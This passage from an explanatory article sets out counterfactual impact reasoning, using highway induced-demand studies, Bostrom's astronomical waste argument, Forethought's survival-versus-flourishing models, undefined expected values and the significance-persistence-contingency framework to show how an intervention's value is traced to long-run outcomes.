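# Counterfactual impact reasoning: tracing an intervention's consequences to the long-run value achieved

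## What it means to follow an intervention's consequences to the end

Counterfactual impact reasoning is a way of judging a proposed action by the difference it makes to the long-run future. The reasoner starts with what the action directly changes and follows each further consequence until reaching an amount of value gained or lost compared with what would have happened anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, explained the method most clearly on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI. Closely related reasoning is used in causal inference, medicine and longtermism, the moral view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

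Whether a road scheme seems worthwhile can depend on how far we trace its consequences. When a city adds lanes to a jammed highway, traffic moves faster at first, and anyone who stops tracing the consequences there will approve the scheme. Houston is widening Interstate 45 in this way at a cost of $13 billion, according to Scientific American's *Widening Highways Doesn’t Fix Traffic. Here’s What Can*. In *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for the UK Department for Transport, Goodwin (2026) accepts that extra capacity makes travel quicker and cheaper for a period.

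But when driving gets easier, people drive more. When London's Great West Road opened in 1925, it immediately carried four and a half times the traffic of the old route, and traffic on the old route did not fall. To find out what happens across whole cities, Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, used data on 228 American metropolitan areas between 1983 and 2003. Cities may build roads because traffic is already growing, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that roads cause traffic. Duranton and Turner instead predicted each area's highways from explorers' routes of 1835 to 1850, the railways of 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstate system, then measured how driving varied with those predictions. Ten per cent more interstate lanes led to about 10.3 per cent more driving on them. Trucks accounted for 19 to 29 per cent of the increase, extra driving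 by households for 9 to 39 per cent, people moving to the area for 5 to 21 per cent, and drivers switching from other roads for at most 10 per cent.

So the new lanes fill up. Anyone who stops here will say that the scheme fails to cure congestion, but it can still have benefits, because the additional drivers are making trips that are worth something to them. Goodwin, who helped write a British government committee's 1994 report on the question, notes that the delays these drivers cause others are usually much larger than their own gain.

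Faster roads also let people live further from work. In *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, Baum-Snow (2007) estimated that each new highway through an American central city cut that city's population by about 18 per cent. He too relied on the 1947 plan, which federal and state officials drew up for trade and defence, not commuting. The population of the central cities fell by 17 per cent between 1950 and 1990, and he estimated that it would have grown by 8 per cent without the interstates.

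Families got bigger houses, and the centres they left lost residents. The number of people who moved doesn't measure how good or bad this was. To work that out, someone has to ask how the move affected people's lives and what those effects led to.

### The quantity to estimate

The intervention is the action, grant, policy or project under evaluation. The baseline is what would happen without it, which often differs from the situation beforehand. In Baum-Snow's sample, central cities held 44.7 million people in 1950, and the same land held 37.1 million in 1990, a before-and-after loss of 7.6 million. But he estimates that without the highways the population would have grown by 8 per cent, to about 48.3 million, so he attributes a loss of about 11 million to the highways.

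Transport planners already work this way, and Goodwin points out that those who ignore how traffic responds to congestion overstate a road scheme's benefit on both sides of the comparison. They overestimate how bad conditions would be without the road, because some drivers would have given up or gone elsewhere, and they overestimate how good conditions will be with it.

Since nobody knows the future, both sides of the comparison have to be expectations. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. With V for the value of the whole future, the target is:

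Counterfactual difference = E[V given the act] − E[V given the baseline]

Suppose the future will be worth either 100 units or nothing, and an act raises the probability of the good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent. The act raises the expected value from 50 to 51 units, a counterfactual difference of 1, although it will most likely not change the outcome.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) illustrates a problem with judging acts by their actual consequences. In its example, someone helps a stranger across a street. The small delay changes which people are later born, and a century later this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Judged by its results, the help was a catastrophe. But beforehand it was just as possible that *not* helping would lead to one, by an equally unpredictable route, so the danger gave nobody a reason not to help.

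### Why the end point lies so far away

The formula doesn't fix how far into the future V should run. British traffic models cover about the next 35 years, which planners extend to 60 or sometimes 100. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument for going vastly further.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many people the reachable universe could support. It takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. A civilisation with advanced technology might extract 10^42 computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. If computers can run minds, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^38 potential human lives, or 10^29 per second. If they can't, and each star instead supports 10 billion biological humans, the loss is still more than 10^13 potential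 lives per second of delay.

The obvious moral is to hurry. Speeding up technology by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom's main point is that this conclusion comes from stopping too soon, because it takes for granted that the settlement will happen at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can influence last for years or decades. If a settled universe would flourish for a billion years, one per cent of that is 10 million years. Hence his result that cutting the risk of never getting there by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, safety beats speed by an enormous margin. (The title causes some confusion here. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, the phrase strictly means the cost of delay, though many writers use it for the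 cost of failure.)

The failure Bostrom had in mind is now called an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. Greaves lists cases without extinction that would qualify, including a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. She also observes that most of the loss in such cases is spread over all the time after the event. An analyst who counted only the deaths in the war would miss most of that loss.

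Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defended a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, pointed out that this goes further than the original argument warrants. The size of the future shows that long-run effects matter most, but not that preventing catastrophe is the best way to have them. A lasting improvement in values or political institutions, which Beckstead calls a trajectory change, might do as much good for the same effort. Bostrom replied that permanent entrapment in a very bad state already counts as an existential catastrophe, and that his concept is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad. He conceded that if they form a continuum, a more complicated calculation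 is necessary. This is a good reason to keep the general formula and treat avoiding catastrophe as one way, perhaps the largest, of making the difference positive. On either view, long-term consequences matter far more than short-term ones, except, Beckstead adds, where the short-term ones have long-term consequences of their own.

Yudkowsky starts from the question, posed in Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, of how intelligent life that began on Earth can achieve an acceptable proportion of its potential value. The resources at stake are the "cosmic endowment", all the stars that probes from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* puts their number at about 4 × 10^20, some 40 million times as many as in Bostrom's calculation, and their worth at 10^54 or more years of good human life. The page labels the second figure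 "extreme handwaving". This uncertainty matters little, because we can compare the proportion of potential value that different interventions would achieve even when the total is very uncertain.

The dilemma also gives a reason to think the tracing has an end. On the view that Arbital attributes to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, life from Earth has two stable states, extinction and superintelligence (minds far more capable than any human). Extinction is stable because new intelligent life is unlikely to arise here afterwards. Superintelligence is supposed to be stable because a sufficiently advanced mind would preserve its goals, good or bad, and pursue them for as long as physics allows. Once either state is reached, most of the future's value is settled and there is little left to trace. The argument that superintelligence is stable concerns minds that do not yet exist. If that argument fails,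 and civilisation keeps drifting between better and worse conditions for millions of years, the tracing has no natural end and an analyst has to average over the drift.

By the same reasoning, anyone who proposes an alternative to solving AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose effects are good, has to show that it is easier or safer than solving the easiest useful version of that problem. They also have to show that success would open a clear path to a good future, because a plan can be much easier or safer than alignment and still do nothing to bring that future about.

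Arbital's *Pivotal act* summarizes the method as a chain in which each step directly causes an event of a kind that would not otherwise have happened, and the last step is a large difference in the percentage of all possible value that the future achieves. The requirement about kind is meant to exclude a familiar sort of argument. Somebody could claim that a wider highway speeds up trade, that trade makes countries richer and friendlier, and that friendlier countries are less likely to destroy one another. Every link might be true, but the highway is one of thousands of inputs to economic growth, so its share of any change at the end of the chain would be minute. Yudkowsky objects that people who argue this way show an influence greater than zero and then present it as a large one.

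He admits that sorting by kind would be unnecessary if analysts could put solid numbers on each intervention, which he thinks unlikely. The sorting loses some information, because "pivotal" covers only the largest differences, while the formula also ranks smaller ones. For example, Yudkowsky calls a rise in the probability of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent highly desirable but not pivotal, while by Bostrom's arithmetic the same rise outweighs 10 million years of delay.

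### What the method takes for granted

Anyone who uses the method has to accept that consequences matter and that value counts equally whenever it occurs. The results depend heavily on the second assumption. With a discount rate of one per cent a year, a life 1,000 years from now would have about one 21,000th of the weight of a life today, and any value achieved around distant stars would count for almost nothing. Bostrom says his conclusion can survive some discounting, but for value this distant the rate would have to be tiny or fall towards zero over time.

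People can use the method without believing that only consequences matter. Someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise whatever the result can work out the counterfactual difference from breaking one, find it positive, and still refuse to do it. V can also stand for things other than pleasure. Bostrom's argument works if value lies in friendship, character or artistic expression, as long as a significant part of that value keeps adding up as more people enjoy it.

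The same formula can give a different verdict, though, if what counts as value changes. On a "person-affecting" view, people who will never exist lose nothing by not existing. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. He put that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes it very important but no longer overwhelming. If people now alive have even a small chance of surviving to share in the settlement of space, they have more to lose from extinction, but the case for speed is also stronger because they may die waiting. Greaves mentions views that give strong priority to preventing suffering, on which early extinction may not be bad at all.

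Some philosophers doubt that anyone can know enough about the far future to apply it at all. For those who try, the work falls into five steps:

1. Measure: choose a scale on which to compare whole futures, such as the fraction of achievable value.
2. Baseline: work out what would happen without the intervention, including what other people would do in its place.
3. Chain: write down each event that leads from the direct effect to the final difference in value.
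4. Persistence: check whether the effect lasts or fades, as the faster journeys on a widened highway do.
5. Probabilities: estimate how likely each link is to hold, and combine the estimates into an expected difference.

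## Choosing the measure: the fraction of achievable value

To subtract one expected value from another, an analyst needs a number for each whole future. Neither population nor wealth will do, because a crowded future can be miserable and people can spend wealth on things that make nobody's life better. In such cases, decision theorists' standard way of getting numbers is to ask which gambles would be worth taking.

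### A scale built from gambles

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply this technique to the future of civilisation in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. They assign a value of 0 to extinction, which they define as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor, and a value of 1 to a "best feasible future". That future sits at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed forecast of how well things could go, so only one outcome in 10,000 would be better.

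We assign a value to any other future by comparing a guarantee of it with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. If the two are equally good when p is 30 per cent, the future is worth 0.3. By the same logic, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than a guarantee of the second.

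Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future worth more than 0.9 a eutopia, and one worth more than 0.5 "mostly great". These thresholds don't affect how value is counted, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55. A future can also score very low and still be far better to live in than today's world.

How low a future scores depends on the scorer's moral view. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives, at peace and with nature restored. Most people would put this near the top of the scale, but someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use has to put it near the bottom. The part of the universe we can affect holds about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would score only one 20-billionth. Someone with this view should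 also give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise.

An analyst who doesn't know which moral view is right might average the scores across views. Moorhouse and MacAskill try this with three utilitarian views, giving each a one-third chance of being correct. In their illustration, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the view that value has no upper limit and 0.8 on each of the two views that give it one. The average is about 0.53.

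This average assumes that all three views agree on how much is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future, and that assumption matters a lot once very bad futures are possible. One view limits how good a future can be but not how bad, so it scores the worst feasible future at −10,000, while the others score it at −1. Suppose a cautious plan offers a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of eutopia and 5 per cent of extinction, while a bold plan offers 70 per cent eutopia, 20 per cent extinction and 10 per cent dystopia. If eutopia and dystopia are the best and worst feasible futures, the cautious plan averages 0.53 and the bold plan averages about −333, almost entirely because of that one view. Moorhouse and MacAskill also tried matching the views in pairs, using outcomes whose value both views seem to agree on, and the bold plan then scored much higher than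 the cautious one. They draw no firm conclusion about which method is right.

They do conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best. One reason is that the values of the different things we care about may multiply together. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average product is only 0.03, while a future in the top thousandth reaches 0.48. A civilisation could do very well on four factors and still lose nearly all the possible value by doing badly on the fifth. If the factors add up instead, a single failure reduces the total much less, and it isn't obvious which model is closer to the truth.

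### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses the scale to ask where most of the loss lies. He treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two numbers:

Expected value ≈ S × F

S, for "Surviving", is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. F, for "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if we do avoid one. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) defines a catastrophe as anything that locks in a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Futures with a catastrophe therefore add almost nothing to the total, and the derivation omits them. Survival in later centuries should be a third factor, but if nobody can affect it now, it multiplies every option equally and makes no difference to the comparison.

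MacAskill's illustrative figures are S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which make the future worth 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 2 per cent of achievable value. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would add as much value as removing all risk of catastrophe.

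In general, the ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)], which varies greatly with S and F. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst compares solving the same share of each problem or adding one percentage point to each of S and F.

| S | F | Flourishing gain ÷ survival gain, same share of each problem solved | Flourishing gain ÷ survival gain, one percentage point added to each |
|---|---|---|---|
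| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 | 99 |

Nobody has measured F. MacAskill once put it below 1 per cent. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse, reports that he now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent, after weighing arguments about how future people might come to agree or trade with one another. With S at 0.8, an F of 1 per cent gives a ratio of 396, so his revision alone changed the ratio by about a factor of ten.

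These ratios measure the size of each problem, not how much anyone can do about it. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences roughly cancel out. People will pay a great deal to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of everyone in the country dying. There is no comparable demand for putting distant galaxies to their best use, for example. This lack of demand leaves flourishing neglected but also makes progress on it difficult. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while rules on who may claim other star systems probably need international agreement. MacAskill regards tractability as the best argument against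 his position, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar priorities.

Multiplying S by F also leaves out a connection between them that matters when tracing a particular intervention. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The averages are 10 per cent and 20 per cent, as in MacAskill's example. But if an intervention prevents a catastrophe, the probability that the world is badly run is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95 per cent. The expected value of the future it saves is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent. Using the average of 10 per cent would overstate the benefit by a factor of about five.

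In the S × F model, value means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Forethought thinks that if only humans died out, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, so a pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals might not reduce the future's value to zero.

### Splitting the impact of a single act

MacAskill and Guive Assadi separate the same two routes for a single act in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. A subscript x marks the act, and b marks the baseline, which for them is an action that wastes the time or money available. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero:

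Impact = P_x K_x − P_b K_b

Adding and subtracting P_x K_b gives:

Impact = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

The term (P_x − P_b) K_b is the act's "existential impact", the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. The term P_x (K_x − K_b) is its "trajectory impact", the value it adds by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Beckstead objected that the early astronomical-waste argument left out this second kind of improvement.

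They apply the formula to an imaginary case called Strong World Government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to unite. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. Write K for the value of a surviving future without the world government. Then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95K:

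- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × K = +0.01K
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95K − K) = −0.05K
- Total: −0.04K

The world government makes the future safer and worse. It would break even only if it removed a 5 per cent risk. (The division between the terms is partly a matter of convention. Valuing the added safety at K_x instead gives +0.0095K and −0.0495K, with the same total.)

Anyone who followed Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would support this government. The 5 per cent loss is an assumption, so the example doesn't show how often real decisions look like this. Governments facing the choice would have a fairly good idea of the risk from bioweapons but almost no idea how much a political system would reduce the value of the next billion years.

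### Whether good futures cluster together

Maxipok could still be a good rule if cases like Strong World Government hardly ever arise. MacAskill and Assadi restate the rule as the testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any act that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an act that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact would achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

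MacAskill and Assadi argue that this would follow from a premise they call Dichotomy, which holds that possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that nothing we do can move an outcome out of those clusters. If differences within a cluster are also small compared with the gap between the clusters, K_x and K_b are nearly equal whatever we do. Trajectory impact then almost vanishes, and only the chance of landing in the good cluster matters. They consider three ways to defend the premise.

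Bostrom suggested that many civilisations, once good enough, would converge on the best path over time. On this view, a civilisation that could achieve 1 per cent of possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent. One argument for this is that selfish wants run out. A person with a billion times today's income would have little left to buy for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending.

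MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Some selfish wants also have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to own more galaxies than a rival. People who do spend on moral causes may choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favourite god. The little evidence available on spending doesn't support the optimists. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield around $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

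People today agree on a lot, including the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may end once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that philosophical progress may not bring agreement either. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them too strange to act on, and if there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

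They are more hopeful about trade. A majority content with a common-sense utopia could keep the Milky Way while a minority that cares about scale settles the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Such trades could produce a cluster of very good futures without moral agreement. They would fail if groups started threatening to create things that others find terrible, because carrying out even a few such threats might outweigh the gains.

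**Bounded value.** If goodness has a fairly low ceiling, most civilisations that survive may come close to it. This fits common intuition, since hardly anyone would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better than common-sense utopia. But the ceiling has to lie in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach and high enough that we haven't already reached it. It also has to apply only to what our civilisation adds. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, our share is so small that each extra unit of good we produce counts for about as much as the last, and the ceiling makes practically no difference.

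**Extremity of the best.** The best use of matter and energy might be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever this use produces "valorium". A civilisation that filled the universe with valorium would be enormously good, and every other future would seem close to worthless by comparison.

There is some evidence that experiences vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure behaves similarly. Most people would also prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their life to a gamble with a 0.1 per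 cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a neutral decade otherwise. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given evidence this thin. They reject one argument for the idea, that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, because something can be rare among possible arrangements and still be built, as working cars are.

Even if the best uses are that much better, the future may not be all or nothing, because different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that make valorium hold 30 per cent of the resources, the future achieves about 30 per cent of its potential, and raising their share to 31 per cent adds about one percentage point. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the authors' summary on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, objected that if space were split among a vast number of groups, their differences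 would average out. Most surviving futures would then have similar totals, and nobody could do much to shift the average. The objection holds if the groups' values vary independently, but not if an early decision, such as a rule about who may settle where, affects all of them at once.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who gives Dichotomy a 50 per cent chance, and otherwise expects futures to vary smoothly in value, should still give middling outcomes substantial probability. They concede an exception if the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false, because the cases where it is true would then dominate the expected value.

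The best defence of maxipok may be more modest than any of these. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which isn't false just because it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The commenter suggested a weaker premise: most of the lasting changes that would take us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good, and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. Trajectory impact would then exist but rarely change a decision. A third commenter noted that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent.

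These replies are persuasive about what governments could agree on, but less so for an analyst comparing two particular projects, who can estimate both terms and add them. MacAskill and Assadi propose looking instead for "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions would change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, by either route. Some people defend maxipok with a separate claim about persistence, that only catastrophes have lasting effects.

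### Futures worse than extinction

Once some futures fall below zero, the formulas need repair. The S × F model assumes that F is positive, and if it were negative, every reduction in the risk of extinction would do harm. The split into existential and trajectory impact has a different gap. It sets the value of a catastrophe at zero whatever we do, so an act that made a permanent tyranny less cruel, without making it less likely, would score nothing. To fix this, let C be the expected value of the future if a catastrophe does happen, and add a term:

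(1 − P_x) C_x − (1 − P_b) C_b

It is unclear how far below zero the scale should run. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly or create ten times as many of these beings. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of the painless end is above 90 per cent. (They give the condition as a chance below 10 per cent, which reverses the odds.) They argue that adding suffering always seems to make things worse, so there is no limit to how bad things can get, even for people who think there is a limit to how good they can get.

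A view with that ceiling but no floor has a disturbing implication. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If a pleasant civilisation around one star is already close to the best possible, a universe devoted to suffering is about 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Any chance of such a universe above one in 10^22 would then make human survival bad in expectation.

One EA Forum commenter doubted that such futures are likely, except where suffering is created as a threat, because beings who found life unbearable would end it. But not all beings have that choice. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, people slaughtered over 70 billion factory-farmed land animals in 2025, and those animals had no say in whether their lives continued. MacAskill gives suffering around four to ten times the weight of happiness and still expects the future to be worth having.

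### Moral views that don't fit the scale

The gambles produce a number only if a moral view meets the four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for expected utility. The view must rank every pair of options (completeness), and if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C (transitivity). If B is worse than A but better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must not change which is better (independence).

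Many people hold views that violate one of these conditions. Someone who thinks a future of great art can't be compared with a future of great happiness rejects completeness, and so can't place both on the scale. Someone who wouldn't accept even the tiniest chance of mass torture for any amount of happiness rejects continuity. For people with such views, an analyst can still trace an intervention's consequences, but has to report the outcomes separately.

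A belief in duties or rights is less of an obstacle, since people who hold it can still rank outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill go further in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) and argue that on any plausible moral theory that includes duties or rights, long-run consequences still largely determine what we ought to do in our most important decisions. To anyone who denies that outcomes can be better or worse at all, MacAskill replies that even they need some way to say that a trillion people being tortured is worse than a billion being slightly unhappy.

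### When the expected value doesn't exist

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, raises a problem for people who accept the scale and all its assumptions. He assumes that a life matters equally whenever it is lived, that a future's value is the sum of the value of its lives, and that we should maximise the expected total. He argues that, on these assumptions, the expected value of the future may be undefined for every act we could choose.

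A coin game shows how this can happen. You toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes one toss you win 2, if it takes two you lose 2, and if it takes three you win 8/3. In general, if it takes n tosses the amount is 2^n / n, with wins and losses alternating. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. The total depends on the order in which you add the terms, and by rearranging them you can get any number. So the game has no expected value, and neither does any larger gamble that includes even a small chance of playing it.

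Wilkinson has a more serious argument than the coin. It starts at some remote date beyond which we have no specific evidence about what will happen. If civilisation has survived until then, it may have spread to many places so far apart that the expansion of the universe stops any of them from affecting the others. One disaster could then no longer destroy everything, and if settlements found new ones at least as fast as old ones die, the total amount of future life could be almost arbitrarily large. That life could be good or bad on average. In his model, the probability of a total value v is roughly proportional to 1/|v|^1.5 when |v| is large. Multiplied by v, this shrinks too slowly for the sum to converge, so the good futures contribute plus infinity, the bad ones minus infinity, and the expected value doesn't exist.

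Wilkinson accepts that physics may rule out endless growth in the amount of life, but says we don't know that it does, and any probability above zero that growth is endless is enough to cause the problem. Setting the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile doesn't help, because the problem comes from the top and bottom 0.01% of the distribution.

The counterfactual difference then becomes one undefined quantity minus another. One repair, which Mark Colyvan first proposed, is to line up the possible outcomes of each act from worst to best, subtract them at each point, and average the differences. This gives sensible answers when an act saves a life today and doesn't affect the distant future, or when it makes future lives more likely to go well. But it gives no answer when an act changes the probability of extinction, which is what existential impact measures.

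Wilkinson favours a stronger method, which cuts equal slices off both ends of the line, averages the differences in what remains, and then shrinks the slices towards zero. Under this method, the future is worth zero if good and bad futures are perfectly balanced, but if good futures outweigh bad ones, reducing the risk of extinction is an improvement, as most people would expect.

The repair has two drawbacks. It breaks the independence condition, one of the four that the gamble scale depends on, so an analyst who adopts it can no longer assume that the numbers on that scale work as described. It also implies that if the future resembles Wilkinson's model and leans towards good, any increase in the probability of survival, however small, is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson accepts that his method might fail for more complicated models of the future.

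The alternative is to give extreme outcomes less weight, which he shows would also remove the problem. The simplest way is to cap the scale at both ends, say at 1 and −1, so that every expected value exists. But anyone who does this has to treat a future twice as good as the best feasible one as no better than it, and be indifferent to doubling the suffering in a future already at the bottom of the scale.

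## Setting the baseline: what would have happened anyway

Once each possible future has a value, an analyst has to decide which one to subtract as the baseline. If the person deciding does nothing, others may still do much the same thing. The baseline therefore has to include who else would act, when, and how well.

Suppose a donor founds a university that produces 1 unit of value a year and closes after 1,000 years. If nobody else would ever have founded it, the donor has added 1,000 units. If another donor would have founded the same university 50 years later, and it would have closed on the same date, the first donor has added only the first 50 years, worth 50 units. If someone else was about to found the same university that week, the first donor has added nothing, even though the university produces the same value in all three cases.

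### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a formula for such cases. It applies to any feature of the world that has value, such as the university, and any event that affects it, such as the donor's gift. Let V be the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and T the time it lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the changes in V and T compared with the baseline. Then:

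- Significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value per year of the extra years
- Persistence = T, how long the feature lasts
- Contingency = ΔT / T, the share of that time that depends on the event

Multiplying the three cancels ΔT and T, leaving ΔV, the difference in value. For the donor whose rival is 50 years behind, significance is 50/50 = 1, persistence is 1,000 and contingency is 50/1,000 = 0.05, so the difference is 1 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 units.

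| Without the donor | Extra years | Contingency | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody founds the university | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Someone founds it 50 years later | 50 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Someone founds it at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People can often guess each factor roughly, and historical events differ so much in value that rough guesses may be enough to rank them.

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. In the baseline it exists only in the middle two, and the event adds the first and the last. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half and significance is 4.5, which multiply to give a difference of 9 units. The earlier start accounts for 1 of those units and the later end for 8.

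If an event only makes something happen sooner, it is worth the time it saves, provided the end date is fixed. This is why Bostrom could treat even long delays in settling space as minor compared with the risk of never settling it. Stars burn out on schedule whether or not anyone uses them, so a late start loses time for good. But suppose the first donor's university lasts 1,000 years, and the rival's would have opened 50 years later and also lasted 1,000 years. The gift then only moves the same 1,000 years of value forward by 50 years, which makes no difference to the total unless we apply a discount rate.

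Speeding up one development can also change the outcome of another. Suppose a technology that stops pandemics would have arrived anyway in 50 years, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a pandemic in the meantime would have ended civilisation. If people use the technology for a million years, its contingency is tiny, yet bringing it forward saves 1 per cent of the value of the future. The remedy is to treat the technology and the survival of civilisation as separate features, apply the formula to each, and add the results. MacAskill and colleagues warn that features whose values simply add up are often hard to find.

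The formula works badly when an event changes how good something is but not how long it lasts. Suppose the rival would have founded the university at once but run it less well, at 0.8 units a year. The first donor then makes a difference of 200 units, but the university lasts 1,000 years either way. ΔT is zero, so contingency is zero and calculating significance requires dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues offer a second set of definitions for such cases, in which significance is V / T and contingency is ΔV / V. The university then has a significance of 1, a persistence of 1,000 and a contingency of 0.2, which multiply to the correct 200 units. This version of contingency is harder to estimate, because it has to cover every way the event changes the feature's value.

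When persistence and contingency are uncertain, averaging each one separately can also give the wrong answer. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the university lasts 1,000 years and a rival would have founded it 50 years later, so the gift adds 50 units. In the other, it lasts only 100 years and nobody else would have founded it, so the gift adds 100. The expected difference is 75. Someone who averages each factor first gets a persistence of 550 and a contingency of 0.525, and multiplies them to reach 289, almost four times too much. This method ignores that the long-lasting university is also the one that would have existed anyway. An analyst can avoid the mistake by working out the difference in each case and then averaging, or by defining contingency as the expected extra years divided by the expected duration, here 75/550.

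### Jobs and grants that someone else would have taken

In career choice, this problem is called replaceability. Benjamin Todd's *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, begins with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, somebody else would probably have taken it, so the difference she makes is less than 100 lives. Todd accepts this argument but thinks people conclude too much from it, because it doesn't show how much less.

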